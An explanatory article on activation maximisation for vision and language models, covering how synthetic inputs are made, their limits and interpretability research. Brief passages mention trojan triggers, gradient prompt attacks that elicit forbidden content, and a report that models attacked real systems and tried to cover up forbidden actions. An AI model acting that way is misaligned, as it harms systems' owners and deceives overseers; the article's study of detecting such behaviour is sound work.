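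A reviewer asked whether any unfamiliar picture would score as badly as the synthetic images, so the team computed new baselines from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has newer photographs of the ImageNet classes, which standard networks label less accurately, and NINCO has photographs of things outside those classes. Within each collection, photographs of the same class resembled one another much more than the synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This kind of unfamiliarity therefore does not fully explain the result.

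### How much the low scores prove

The low scores in the earliest layers are weak evidence, because a synthetic image can show a recognisable cat with different colours and textures from a photograph. The scale is also very sensitive there. If two photographs of cats are barely more alike than a cat and a pizza, a small difference in similarity can move the score from 1 to 0. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) repeated the comparison in response to an early version of the paper. Their unscaled similarities for the three kinds of image were close together through most of the network and separated only near the end.

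Geirhos and colleagues accept that low-level features may differ, but point out that the score was also low in the middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects. These layers matter more because an image that explains how the network recognises cats should activate their units much as photographs of cats do.

The higher scores in the last third don't prove that the network processes the image normally. Different activity in earlier layers can produce similar activations later on, and the search was designed to produce a high activation at the end. Even a high score in every layer would not ensure that a viewer interprets the image correctly. If all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass, a realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a viewer would probably conclude that the unit responds to cows.

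The experiment also covered only one network and one way of making the images. It tested only units in the last layer, not those inside the network, which provide most of the features in an explanation such as "fur and a snout".

### Images that do better

Tagade and Rumbelow changed the method to make the network's activations more natural. They optimised pixels directly instead of waves, penalised large differences between neighbouring pixels, and used much stronger random transformations. Their search started from an image to which the network gave roughly equal scores for every class. They then compared the new images for 11 random classes with the average activations of 100 photographs from each class:

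| Compared with the class average | ResNet-18 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic images | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photographs of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photographs of other classes | 0.41 | 0.40 |

These figures are rank correlations averaged over all layers. On the scale above, the new images would score about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1, so they were closer to the class average than a typical photograph was.

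Three ResNet-18 examples made with the 2017 recipe did much worse, with correlations of 0.33 for "mosquito net", 0.31 for "flute" and 0.22 for "Alaskan malamute". All three are below the average for photographs of unrelated classes. Three examples are few, but they suggest that the original finding is not limited to InceptionV1, and they show that the result depends heavily on how the image is made.

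Tagade and Rumbelow tried 125 settings for the random transformations and kept the one that gave the highest similarity. The high scores call for caution because this partly optimised for the score they reported. However, they tuned the settings only on the goldfish class in ResNet-18, which was not among the 11 test classes, and the images also did well on InceptionV1, so the high scores are not just the result of fitting the test cases.

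A synthetic image can match the average activations of a class without resembling any photograph in it. If half the photographs activate two units at 4 and 0, and the other half at 0 and 4, the average is 2 and 2. A synthetic image that activates both units at 2 matches this average, although no photograph activates them that way.

Natural activations also do not guarantee that the image shows everything the network uses. Tagade and Rumbelow later entered their method in a contest to find trojans, hidden triggers planted in a network. They explain in *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) that they stopped maximising the logit for this task because the strong features the network had learned from ordinary photographs tended to hide subtler ones, including the trojans.

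Many class images also fail the simpler test of whether the network gives them their intended label. On the four networks Görgün and colleagues tested besides ResNet50, 9% to 66% of MACO images passed, compared with 90% to 100% of VITAL images. ResNet50 labelled one MACO image of a Maltese dog "silky terrier", with "coral reef" as its second choice. For real photographs of Maltese dogs, its second choice was the Lhasa, another small dog.

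Görgün and colleagues also compared photographs and synthetic images of five dog breeds in the layer just before the logits. The photographs formed a separate cluster for each breed. The images from the Fourier method gathered at one point away from all the photographs, while the VITAL images lay near the centres of the right clusters. This agreement is encouraging, but it is partly built into VITAL's objective.

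The same applies to *Feature Accentuation*. It reports that the network processes the method's images along a natural circuit, but the method uses a penalty that keeps their activations in an early layer close to those of a photograph. These methods show that a synthetic image can produce fairly natural activations, but they don't validate interpretations based on images from the 2017 recipe.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

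A maximising image would show the unit's response to only one input, even if the network processed that image exactly like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues asked how much a person could work out from it about the unit's other responses.

They treat a unit as a function f that gives each image x an activation between 0 and 1. The image is a list of d values, also between 0 and 1. The viewer receives more than real searches can promise, namely the images with the very lowest and very highest activations, together with those activations:

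Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

The viewer then applies some rule D, which turns this information into a predicted activation for every possible image. The error is the largest gap between the prediction and the true activation:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = max over x of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

A viewer with no insight into the feature can keep the error to at most (f_max − f_min)/2 by always predicting the value halfway between f_min and f_max. The images are useful in this sense only if they allow a better prediction.

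Suppose an image has a single value x, and consider two units that compute x¹⁰ and x^0.1. Both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so the viewer gets the same information about both. At x = 0.5, their activations are 0.001 and 0.93. The viewer has to make the same prediction for both units, so it will be wrong by about 0.47 or more for at least one. The viewer also cannot tell whether a unit's activation at this point is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

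The first main theorem extends this to whole classes of functions, including neural networks. For every rule D and every function f in the class, there is another function f′ in the same class such that:

Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and ‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

However the viewer interprets the images, another function of the same kind would have produced the same images, and the viewer could predict that function's outputs no better than by guessing the midpoint of its range.

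The proof uses a pair of functions like the two powers of x, but with an even larger difference:

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1)

f₂(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − 2x)

f₁ and f₂ both go from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, f₁ is still 0 while f₂ is already 1, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. A very small network can compute either function, so the theorem does not depend on strange functions that no network would learn.

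The second theorem concerns the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the halfway value, and let 1[·] equal 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For every rule D and every f in the class that is not constant, there is an f′ in the class with the same minimum and maximum for which:

‖1[f′ > m] − 1[D(Φ(f′)) > m]‖∞ = 1

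This means that for at least one image, the viewer picks the wrong half of the range.

Geirhos and colleagues then considered what the viewer might know about the unit beforehand. The table shows when this knowledge, together with the images, guarantees a correct prediction:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Exact activation | Activation within a chosen error | Closer to maximum or minimum |
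|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is part of a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise its expected error | No | No | No |
| Its activation changes at a rate of at most L | No | No | Only for small L |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls as the input values increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No | No | No |
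| It is a weighted sum of several input values plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted value of one input plus a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A limit L on the rate of change helps because it rules out sudden jumps. Suppose a unit has one input, x, and its output goes from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, the output has to follow a straight line between those points. If L is 2, both f₁ and f₂ are possible again.

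The result for weighted sums is more surprising, because these are the simplest functions that depend on a whole image. Suppose an image has two pixels, and two units compute:

A = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂)

B = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

Features A and B both have an activation of 1 when the first pixel is white and the second is black, and 0 when the colours are reversed. They have the same maximising and minimising inputs. But if both pixels are white, A's activation is 0.9 and B's is 0.1.

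This example relies on pixel values being limited to the range 0 to 1. An L2 penalty would distinguish the units, because the solution would then reflect the size of each weight, as in the earlier two-pixel example. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that regularisation could make prediction reliable for functions this simple. Regularisation does not solve the problem for a deep network, whose response to each pixel depends on the other pixels.

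Adding more images does not solve the problem in general either. Two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still differ greatly nearby. The theory therefore also applies to dataset examples, even though these are real photographs and pass the activation check automatically.

### No guarantee is not the same as usually wrong

Each "No" in the table means that no method of interpreting the images works for every function in that class. It does not measure how often people will be wrong about the units of real networks. A viewer may correctly predict how a given unit behaves. The theorems guarantee only that the same reasoning would fail for another possible unit with the same images.

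The standard is also very strict because it uses the largest error over all possible images, including noise and blends of two pictures. A viewer who predicts a unit's activation well for nearly every photograph but badly for one meaningless pattern still fails it. Someone who wants to know how a classifier treats photographs could reasonably accept that failure.

Geirhos and colleagues discuss the apparent conflict with experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance. They argue that people who succeed on one unit will fail on another that has the same images. This would matter in practice if training were equally likely to produce both units, but training may favour units that people find easy to predict. Whether it does is unknown, and finding out would require a much better theory of which functions training tends to produce.

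Tagade and Rumbelow make a different objection, that ordinary test sets cannot guarantee anything about unknown inputs either. Two networks can give the same answers on every test image and disagree on the next one. That is true, but a large random sample of photographs can still be used to estimate statistically how the network will do on more photographs from the same source. One maximising input cannot be used this way, because the search deliberately chose the most extreme case.

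The theorems also assume a viewer with no access to the network, whereas a researcher can usually measure the activation for any photograph instead of predicting it from two images. The theorems are therefore a strong reason to test interpretations of the images rather than to stop making them.

### Networks that might be easier to read

One way to address the problem that a unit could be almost any function is to build networks whose units have a simpler form. Geirhos and colleagues tested part of this idea on 84 units of InceptionV1 for which they had data from human prediction experiments. For each unit, they started a search from each of the 20 photographs that activated it most, and measured how much the direction of the gradient changed from one step to the next. A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, so a small change suggests that the unit is close to linear around the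 photograph.

People were better at predicting units whose gradients changed less at the start of the search (the correlation between this change and the human scores was −0.36). This correlation was weaker when the team included all 512 steps. A second measure, how far the search strayed from a straight line between the first and last images, had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02). The team considers the evidence preliminary. It would be more convincing if someone trained networks to have more linear units and found that people could predict them better.

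Adversarial training is another candidate, because it discourages sudden changes in a network's output. Geirhos and colleagues found that synthetic images and photographs produced more similar ranges of activation in a robust ResNet-50 than in an ordinary network. Some units responded slightly more strongly to a photograph than to the synthetic image. The synthetic images are therefore less extreme in such a network. However, the guarantee in the table requires a very small limit L, and nobody has shown that a useful classifier can meet that limit.

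### Exploring with the images and confirming with photographs

In a poster about their paper, Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to explore and generate hypotheses, not to confirm them. The paper also recommends always combining the images with other methods, including dataset examples, and running the activation check on any new way of making them.

Someone who controls a network can alter it so that it behaves normally on photographs while the synthetic inputs that maximise its features show unrelated pictures. The images therefore cannot be used to verify a model that someone else trained.

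Zhou and colleagues point out a bias in collecting every dataset photograph above a chosen activation. High activations are rare, so most of the collection may be only just above the threshold. If 1,000 photographs exceed an activation of 5 and only 100 of them exceed 6, raising the threshold from 5 to 6 removes 900 photographs, and the feature may appear to mean something else. Taking only the nine strongest photographs avoids this problem but shows only the extremes. It is therefore better to show a maximising input alongside photographs sampled from several levels of activation.

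Tagade and Rumbelow's image for the "academic gown" class of a ResNet-18 prominently showed a light-skinned face, which suggested that the network might do worse on people with darker skin. To test this, they collected about 50 photographs each of lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people in gowns. The network labelled 72.5% of the photographs correctly for lighter-skinned people and 60% for darker-skinned people. The difference is in the predicted direction, but with so few photographs it could easily be due to chance.

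The synthetic image for "mortarboard", the flat graduation cap, showed a much weaker face than the image for "academic gown". Tagade and Rumbelow therefore predicted that the network would confuse the two classes when a photograph showed a mortarboard and a face but no gown. The network correctly classified 92.3% of mortarboard photographs without a face and 70.5% of those with one, and the average probability it gave to "academic gown" rose from 0.05 to 0.25. The evidence that faces affected the label came from this test on photographs, which the synthetic images had prompted.

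## Maximising text for features in language models

A network can take a synthetic image as input even if the image looks like no photograph, but most of the points that a search over text passes through do not correspond to any text.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the first layer, the model converts each token to a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, but there are no words partway between "green" and "red". Gradient ascent can change an embedding in small steps, but almost none of the resulting lists of numbers is the embedding of any token.

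### Optimising something that is not yet a word

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, measured how far the results of such a search are from real language in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each of 924 units, they searched for the single "word" that activates it most, allowing any mixture of BERT's 30,522 tokens. These optimised "words" produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with only 1.3 for the best real word for each unit.

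The optimised inputs did not resemble words. Their cosine similarity to the nearest real word embedding averaged 0.12. For comparison, "sofa" has a similarity of 0.67 to "couch" and 0.15 to "unit". Rounding each input to the nearest word does not help, because for 99.7% of the units that word was not the one that activated the unit most.

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single units do not represent distinct items such as words. Their experiment supports this only weakly, because the search had no regulariser and BERT never receives such mixtures in normal use. An unconstrained image search also produces noise, even for units that clearly respond to fur. When the team maximised 250 to 450 units together, they got vectors close to real words, but they had chosen each group because a particular word activated it.

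A better approach lets the optimiser mix tokens at first and then forces it to choose one. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, did this with a technique called Gumbel-softmax. At each position in the text, every token v has a score sᵥ, which the optimiser changes, and a share of the mixture:

pᵥ = exp((sᵥ + gᵥ)/τ) / Σᵤ exp((sᵤ + gᵤ)/τ)

Here gᵥ is random noise, which makes the search try different tokens, and τ is a temperature that falls during the search. Without the noise, three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have shares of 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1. At 0.25, the first token's share rises to 98%, so the mixture is almost a single token.

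Poerner and colleagues tested the method on a small model trained on image captions, part of which predicted what the described scene looks like. For one unit in that part, the five-word caption phrase with the highest activation was "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", at 48.4. The optimised phrase, "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", reached 64.5. The search dropped "a" and "and", much as an image search should drop the branch if a unit responds only to the bird. From the captions alone, these words might have seemed to matter. Another unit helped predict the word "race". The best caption phrase for it was about horses, while the optimised one mentioned motorcycles too.

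The technique was much less reliable on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started from sentences that already activated a unit strongly and often ended with a lower activation. In one search, the best word for the position was "hands", but its share of the mixture fell so low early that the optimiser could not return to it. The final candidates were word fragments that barely activated the unit. Another unit responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, so its activation did not rise gradually as the search approached "for".

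### Swapping real tokens

Later methods keep the text real at every step. They come from research on attacks, where people look for prompts that make a language model produce forbidden content. The computer replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient to decide which replacements are worth trying:

change in activation ≈ g · (e_new − e_old)

Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and g is the gradient of the activation with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass gives an estimate for every possible swap. For a prompt of 12 tokens and a vocabulary the size of BERT's, that is about 366,000 swaps.

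The estimate assumes that the activation changes linearly between the two embeddings, which is often wrong over such a large step. The algorithm therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist prompts, then runs a sample of them through the model and keeps the one with the highest measured activation.

Used alone, this produces gibberish that activates the unit. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, added a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

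L(t) = f(t) − λ · C(t), with C(t) = −(1/n) Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the unit's activation, and p is the probability the language model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. C is the cross-entropy, which is low for fluent text. C averages 3.7 for 12-token passages of the Pile, a large text collection, and Thompson and colleagues treat anything below about 6 as ordinary text.

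The weight λ on cross-entropy determines which prompt scores higher. For one unit in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, the text "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap" has an activation of 2.59 and a cross-entropy of 4.40. A less readable string, beginning "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours", has an activation of 6.71 and a cross-entropy of 11.96. The second string scores higher when λ = 0.1 (5.51 against 2.15), but the first scores higher when λ = 1 (−1.81 against −5.25).

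Thompson and colleagues found no reliable way to choose λ in advance, so they searched with eight values between 0.1 and 10 at once. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 copies of each prompt, and in each copy replace one token with a shortlisted one.
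4. Run all 256 copies through the model, and measure their activation and cross-entropy.
5. For each value of λ, keep the copy with the highest L. The same copy may win for several values.

The computer repeats steps 2 to 5 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it discards all but one prompt, because the search otherwise tends to get stuck. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card and produces a range of prompts, from fairly fluent ones to gibberish with a higher activation. The researcher then chooses among them.

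### What fluent dreaming found

Thompson and colleagues studied one unit in the tenth layer of Pythia-12B in detail, with 60 runs from different random prompts. Strong activations almost always came from phrases that introduce an example:

| Optimised text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
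| "arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |

The unit also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and to misspellings such as "exmaple". Some prompts combined several triggers, as in "ie for example", which suggests that the model detects several phrases and adds up the results. People rarely write such combinations, so a search through ordinary text would probably not find them.

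Below an activation of 5, many unrelated prompts activated the unit, so "example" describes only its strongest responses. The highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so a single run could easily have missed the pattern. For a unit in the third layer, even the strongest prompts had no clear theme. They contained words such as "modules" and "depending", and list numbers such as "1:".

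A fluency penalty can add words to the prompt that are unrelated to the unit, just as an image regulariser can add a whole pepper to a picture. Such additions are easier to check for in text than in images. Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token and recorded how much the activation fell. If every replacement lowers the activation sharply, the exact word matters, but if some leave it unchanged, the word may be there only for fluency.

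The method outperformed dataset examples mostly outside ordinary text. For the "example" unit, optimised prompts with a cross-entropy of 4 had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than comparable passages in 500 million tokens of the Pile. Thompson and colleagues also tried random directions in seven layers. Optimisation clearly beat a scan of 100 million tokens when cross-entropy was unlimited, but the scan did slightly better when they required a cross-entropy below 6. Optimising therefore gains little activation for someone studying how a model treats normal text. It does take less compute for a single unit, though one scan of a collection can serve thousands of units.

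### From a description to a text

In a newer method, an AI agent first studies the unit and writes a description, and a language model then composes text to fit it. This reverses the earlier order of optimising a text and then naming what it shows. Because a language model writes the text, no penalty is needed to keep it fluent. Agents that name image features do much the same when they prompt an image generator to test a name.

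Goodfire used this approach in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (November 2026). Tigges and colleagues studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, which runs only some groups of its units for each token. The model predicts text almost as well without the weakest 92.2% of its unit activations, so the study concentrates on strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each unit's range.

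For each unit, the team traced which earlier units drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own computational role. Most units had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A unit can therefore have one role even if the passages that activate it look unrelated. Research agents then ran experiments and wrote a short description of the unit, which the team tested in three ways.

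In the detection test, a judge model read the description and predicted whether the unit would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time at telling activating passages from random text. This shows that the descriptions are broadly about the right subject, but random text is an easy comparison. Suppose a unit responds only to Colorado, but its description is "American states". Few random passages mention any state, so this description would score almost as well as the correct one. Passages about Utah and Wyoming would reveal the mistake, because the judge would predict that the unit fires when it doesn't.

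The test may also miss a description that is too narrow. One unit in the study responds mainly to text about Colorado and, rarely, to text about tornadoes. If few of the test passages are about tornadoes, a description that omits them will score almost as well as one that includes them.

A judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong most of the times it predicts an activation. Suppose a unit fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where the unit fires and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 1,000 random passages, it would flag about 50 by mistake and about one correctly.

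In the more demanding simulation test, the team switched off a unit, which made the model's predictions worse. They then used the unit's description to simulate its activation token by token, and measured how much of the damage the simulated values repaired. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. For example, if switching off a unit raised the prediction error by 0.010, and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, 73% would be about 0.006.

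A description does well here only if it predicts how strongly the unit fires and on which tokens, at least where this affects the model's output. The figure covers only strong activations and the loss of a single unit, and 27% of the restorable damage remained. If thousands of units were replaced with simulations at once, the errors could add up or interfere with one another, so the result does not mean that a set of descriptions could replace 73% of the model.

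The third test is the closest to activation maximisation. Text written from the descriptions activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions identify something that causes the activation, because text written from a description of something merely correlated with it would rarely activate a unit that strongly.

A record activation does not show that the description is complete, though. A writer who knows only that a unit responds to "for example" may set a record by filling a paragraph with that phrase, without learning that the unit also responds to "ejemplo". The text may also be as unusual as "ie for example", which does little to explain the moderate activations that make up most of the unit's behaviour. Tigges and colleagues report that the more strongly a unit fires, the more precisely they can describe it.

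A writer model bases its text on a description of the feature, so it is unlikely to produce "exmaple" unless the description suggests misspellings. A gradient search needs no hypothesis and can find triggers that nobody expected, but it gets stuck easily and its best results are hard to read. A researcher could use the gradient search to find candidate triggers and the writer model to test them in natural sentences.

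### Single units or autoencoder features

All of these methods also apply to features from a sparse autoencoder, since the objective f(t) can be any number that has a gradient with respect to the tokens. Thompson and colleagues thought this would be a valuable extension of their work but did not test it. It seemed a natural next step because researchers at the time expected autoencoder features to be much easier to interpret than units.

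That expectation has since weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that units are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and built a method for tracing circuits directly through units. In a sparse basis, a few components account for most of an effect. This makes explanations shorter but does not ensure that each component has a clear meaning, so the description tests by Tigges and colleagues are a useful addition.

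Text that maximises an autoencoder feature may partly reflect the autoencoder's errors. But if a concept is spread over many units, text that maximises any one of them will show only part of the concept.

Maximising text does not show how a unit or autoencoder feature affects the model's output. Automated descriptions can omit this too. Shone and Dunlap note that an existing description of when the unit that promotes the word "John" activates does not mention "John". The tracing by Tigges and colleagues is partly a response to this problem, because it includes the later units that use the feature's output.

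### From full decomposition to particular problems

A complete account of a model would describe every unit or feature and how they interact. Producing such an account was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways to describe what a model is doing at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

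Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. People who read only a model's words may therefore miss more of what it does. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out what led to this behaviour.

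Work of this kind starts from a behaviour and looks for the few features behind it, so it does not need a description of every unit. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried this approach with single units in open models, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These units detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a unit's output to the model's internal activity steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

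Shone and Dunlap also compared the units of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. In another case, they examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the units helped show how it was hidden.

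## Judging whether the decision was sound

Suppose a researcher has found that a network labelled a photograph "dog" mainly because one of its features detected fur texture. Tests on new photographs suggest that the feature does respond to fur texture, and suppressing it lowers the "dog" logit. The researcher now knows why the network chose the label, but not whether fur texture was a good reason.

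### Use, prediction and acceptability

Three questions are easy to confuse here:

- Did the network use the feature? Maximising inputs help to identify the feature, and attribution and internal edits show how much it affected the score.
- Does the feature predict the label? To find out, someone has to count how often the two occur together in photographs like those the network will meet.
- Is the feature an acceptable reason here? The answer depends on what the label means, where people use the network and what its errors cost.

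Activation maximisation can help show which features a network uses, but not whether those features justify its decision. The search requires a network and a regulariser, but no labels or information about the consequences of errors. So the input that maximises a given fur unit is the same whether 99% or 10% of the furry things in a collection are dogs.

A correct label doesn't show that the decision was sound. If a hairless dog is lying on a fur coat, a network that relies on fur to recognise dogs will correctly label the image "dog", but it will do so because of the coat and would give the same label if the dog weren't there.

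### A dog detector that relies on fur

A simplified detector might label a photograph "dog" whenever it finds fur texture. In a test on 1,000 photographs of dogs and 1,000 of vehicles, furniture and food, it might miss 10 hairless dogs and mislabel 20 photographs that contain a fur coat or sheepskin rug. It would then be right 98.5% of the time.

The detector's accuracy depends on what else is in the collection. If 200 of the photographs without fur showed cats instead, the detector would label those "dog" too, and its accuracy would fall to 88.5%. In a clothing catalogue with 300 fur coats and 10 furry dogs, only about 3% of the photographs it labelled "dog" would contain a dog.

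The cost of errors matters as well. Suppose a second detector relies on the animal's shape. It misses only one dog but wrongly accepts 60 other photographs:

| Detector | Dogs missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if every error costs 1 | Cost if a missed dog costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 10 | 20 | 98.5% | 30 | 1,020 |
| Shape | 1 | 60 | 97.0% | 61 | 160 |

Fur is the better basis for sorting a family album, where all errors are about equally annoying, but shape, despite its lower accuracy, is much better for a car that has to brake for dogs.

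Anyone can calculate these figures by counting errors, without knowing what the detector relies on. Someone who knows that it relies on fur can also predict trouble with coats and hairless dogs before anyone has tested them, and collect photographs to check. The 98.5% figure doesn't reveal either problem.

### Texture and shape

Real classifiers may also rely on texture where people would rely on shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with images whose shape and texture came from different objects. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A ResNet-50 labelled that cat "Indian elephant". People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as cat or elephant.

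*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the usual score as a formula:

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of images that the person or network classified by shape, and N_texture is the number classified by texture. Answers that match neither do not count. The results were:

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
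| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The training photographs explain much of this. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the shape of most objects. The correct ImageNet label was still among its five best guesses for 70% of photographs. They also repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. Another ResNet-50, trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than the standard network (76.7% against 76.1%), so high accuracy does not require relying on texture.

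A higher shape bias score is not good evidence that a network has learned more about shape. If one network classifies 60 conflicting images by shape and 20 by texture, and another classifies 6 by shape and 2 by texture, both have a shape bias of 75%, although the second hardly recognises anything. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) therefore measures the use of each cue separately. By that measure, adversarial training doesn't increase a network's use of either cue, while training on a mixture of altered images increases its use of both. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing texture from the background of the test images raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted photographs did.

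In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the forced choice by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring the effect. They concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape (an ear or a paw, for example, as opposed to the outline of the whole dog). Modern training methods and newer designs, including vision transformers, reduced this reliance considerably.

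Recent models vary in how much they rely on texture rather than shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard vision models still mostly followed texture on a small set of images in which shape and texture conflicted, while models trained with guidance from language moved markedly towards shape. The wording of the question also affects models that answer questions about images. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that neutral prompts often gave results similar to those from prompts about shape, while prompts about texture shifted the answers more. A classifier's age or design is therefore not a safe basis for assuming that it does or doesn't rely on fur.

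Texture seems a reasonable way to tell a forest from a wheat field, so a model that relies on it is not necessarily deciding badly. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite and aerial images relied on texture more than other models did, and that models for medical images relied most on colour.

### Faults that people noticed in the images

The dumbbell images of 2015 are the best-known case of finding a questionable feature by looking at maximising inputs. Mordvintsev and colleagues used a fork to explain what they were looking for. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, so a good image of what the network has learned about forks should show these, but its colour and size don't matter. Every dumbbell in the images had an arm attached, which by the same standard did not belong there.

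Arms probably did predict the label "dumbbell" in the training photographs, but they would be a bad reason for applying it when counting stock in a sports shop. The synthetic images do not show how much the association with arms harms the network's accuracy. Measuring that would require testing the network on dumbbells lying on a rack and on arms holding something else, and the 2015 post reports no such test.

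Four years later, a similar discovery led to a test. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, wanted an overview of everything a layer detects, because looking at single units shows too little of how they work together. They built an activation atlas of InceptionV1 as follows:

1. Run one million ImageNet photographs through the network and record the activations at one random position in each.
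2. Arrange these million lists of numbers on a flat map, with similar lists close together.
3. Divide the map into a grid and average the lists in each cell.
4. Make a synthetic image for each average, by looking for an image whose activations point in the same direction.
5. Estimate which classes each cell supports, by multiplying activations by gradients.

For the search in step 4, they maximised:

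(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

Here v is the cell's average, h is the list of activations that the synthetic image produces at one position, and n is a constant. A larger n puts more weight on the angle between v and h and less on the size of the activations.

In a middle layer, the parts of the atlas that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the water helps to distinguish the two. Most people would accept these as reasons, although the network might fail to recognise a fireboat in a dry dock, where there is no water around it.

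Other associations were stranger. When the team compared the cells for "grey whale" and "great white shark", one cell that favoured the shark looked like a baseball. The same detector apparently responded to the red stitching on a ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the label to "great white shark", and a larger ball changed it to "baseball". A comparison of "snorkel" and "scuba diver" suggested that the network used its steam locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Noodles made the network more likely to choose "wok" over "frying pan", probably because the training photographs contained more woks with noodles.

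Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs. The patches changed the label to the predicted class in about 40% of the photographs, or half when the team chose the best corner and size. They also tested patches of random noise, to make sure that their own patches did more than cover up the original object. The associations that people had predicted from synthetic images were therefore real.

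Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably. The team also stresses that many class comparisons revealed nothing similar. The atlas depends on the choice of photographs and on the grid size, since averaging over a large cell can hide a feature.

Whether these associations matter again depends on how the network is used. Baseballs don't appear near whales at sea, so a whale survey could ignore the baseball association unless someone wanted to deceive the network. The noodle association would be a problem for a shop that photographs its frying pans with food in them.

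### Searching for units that stand out

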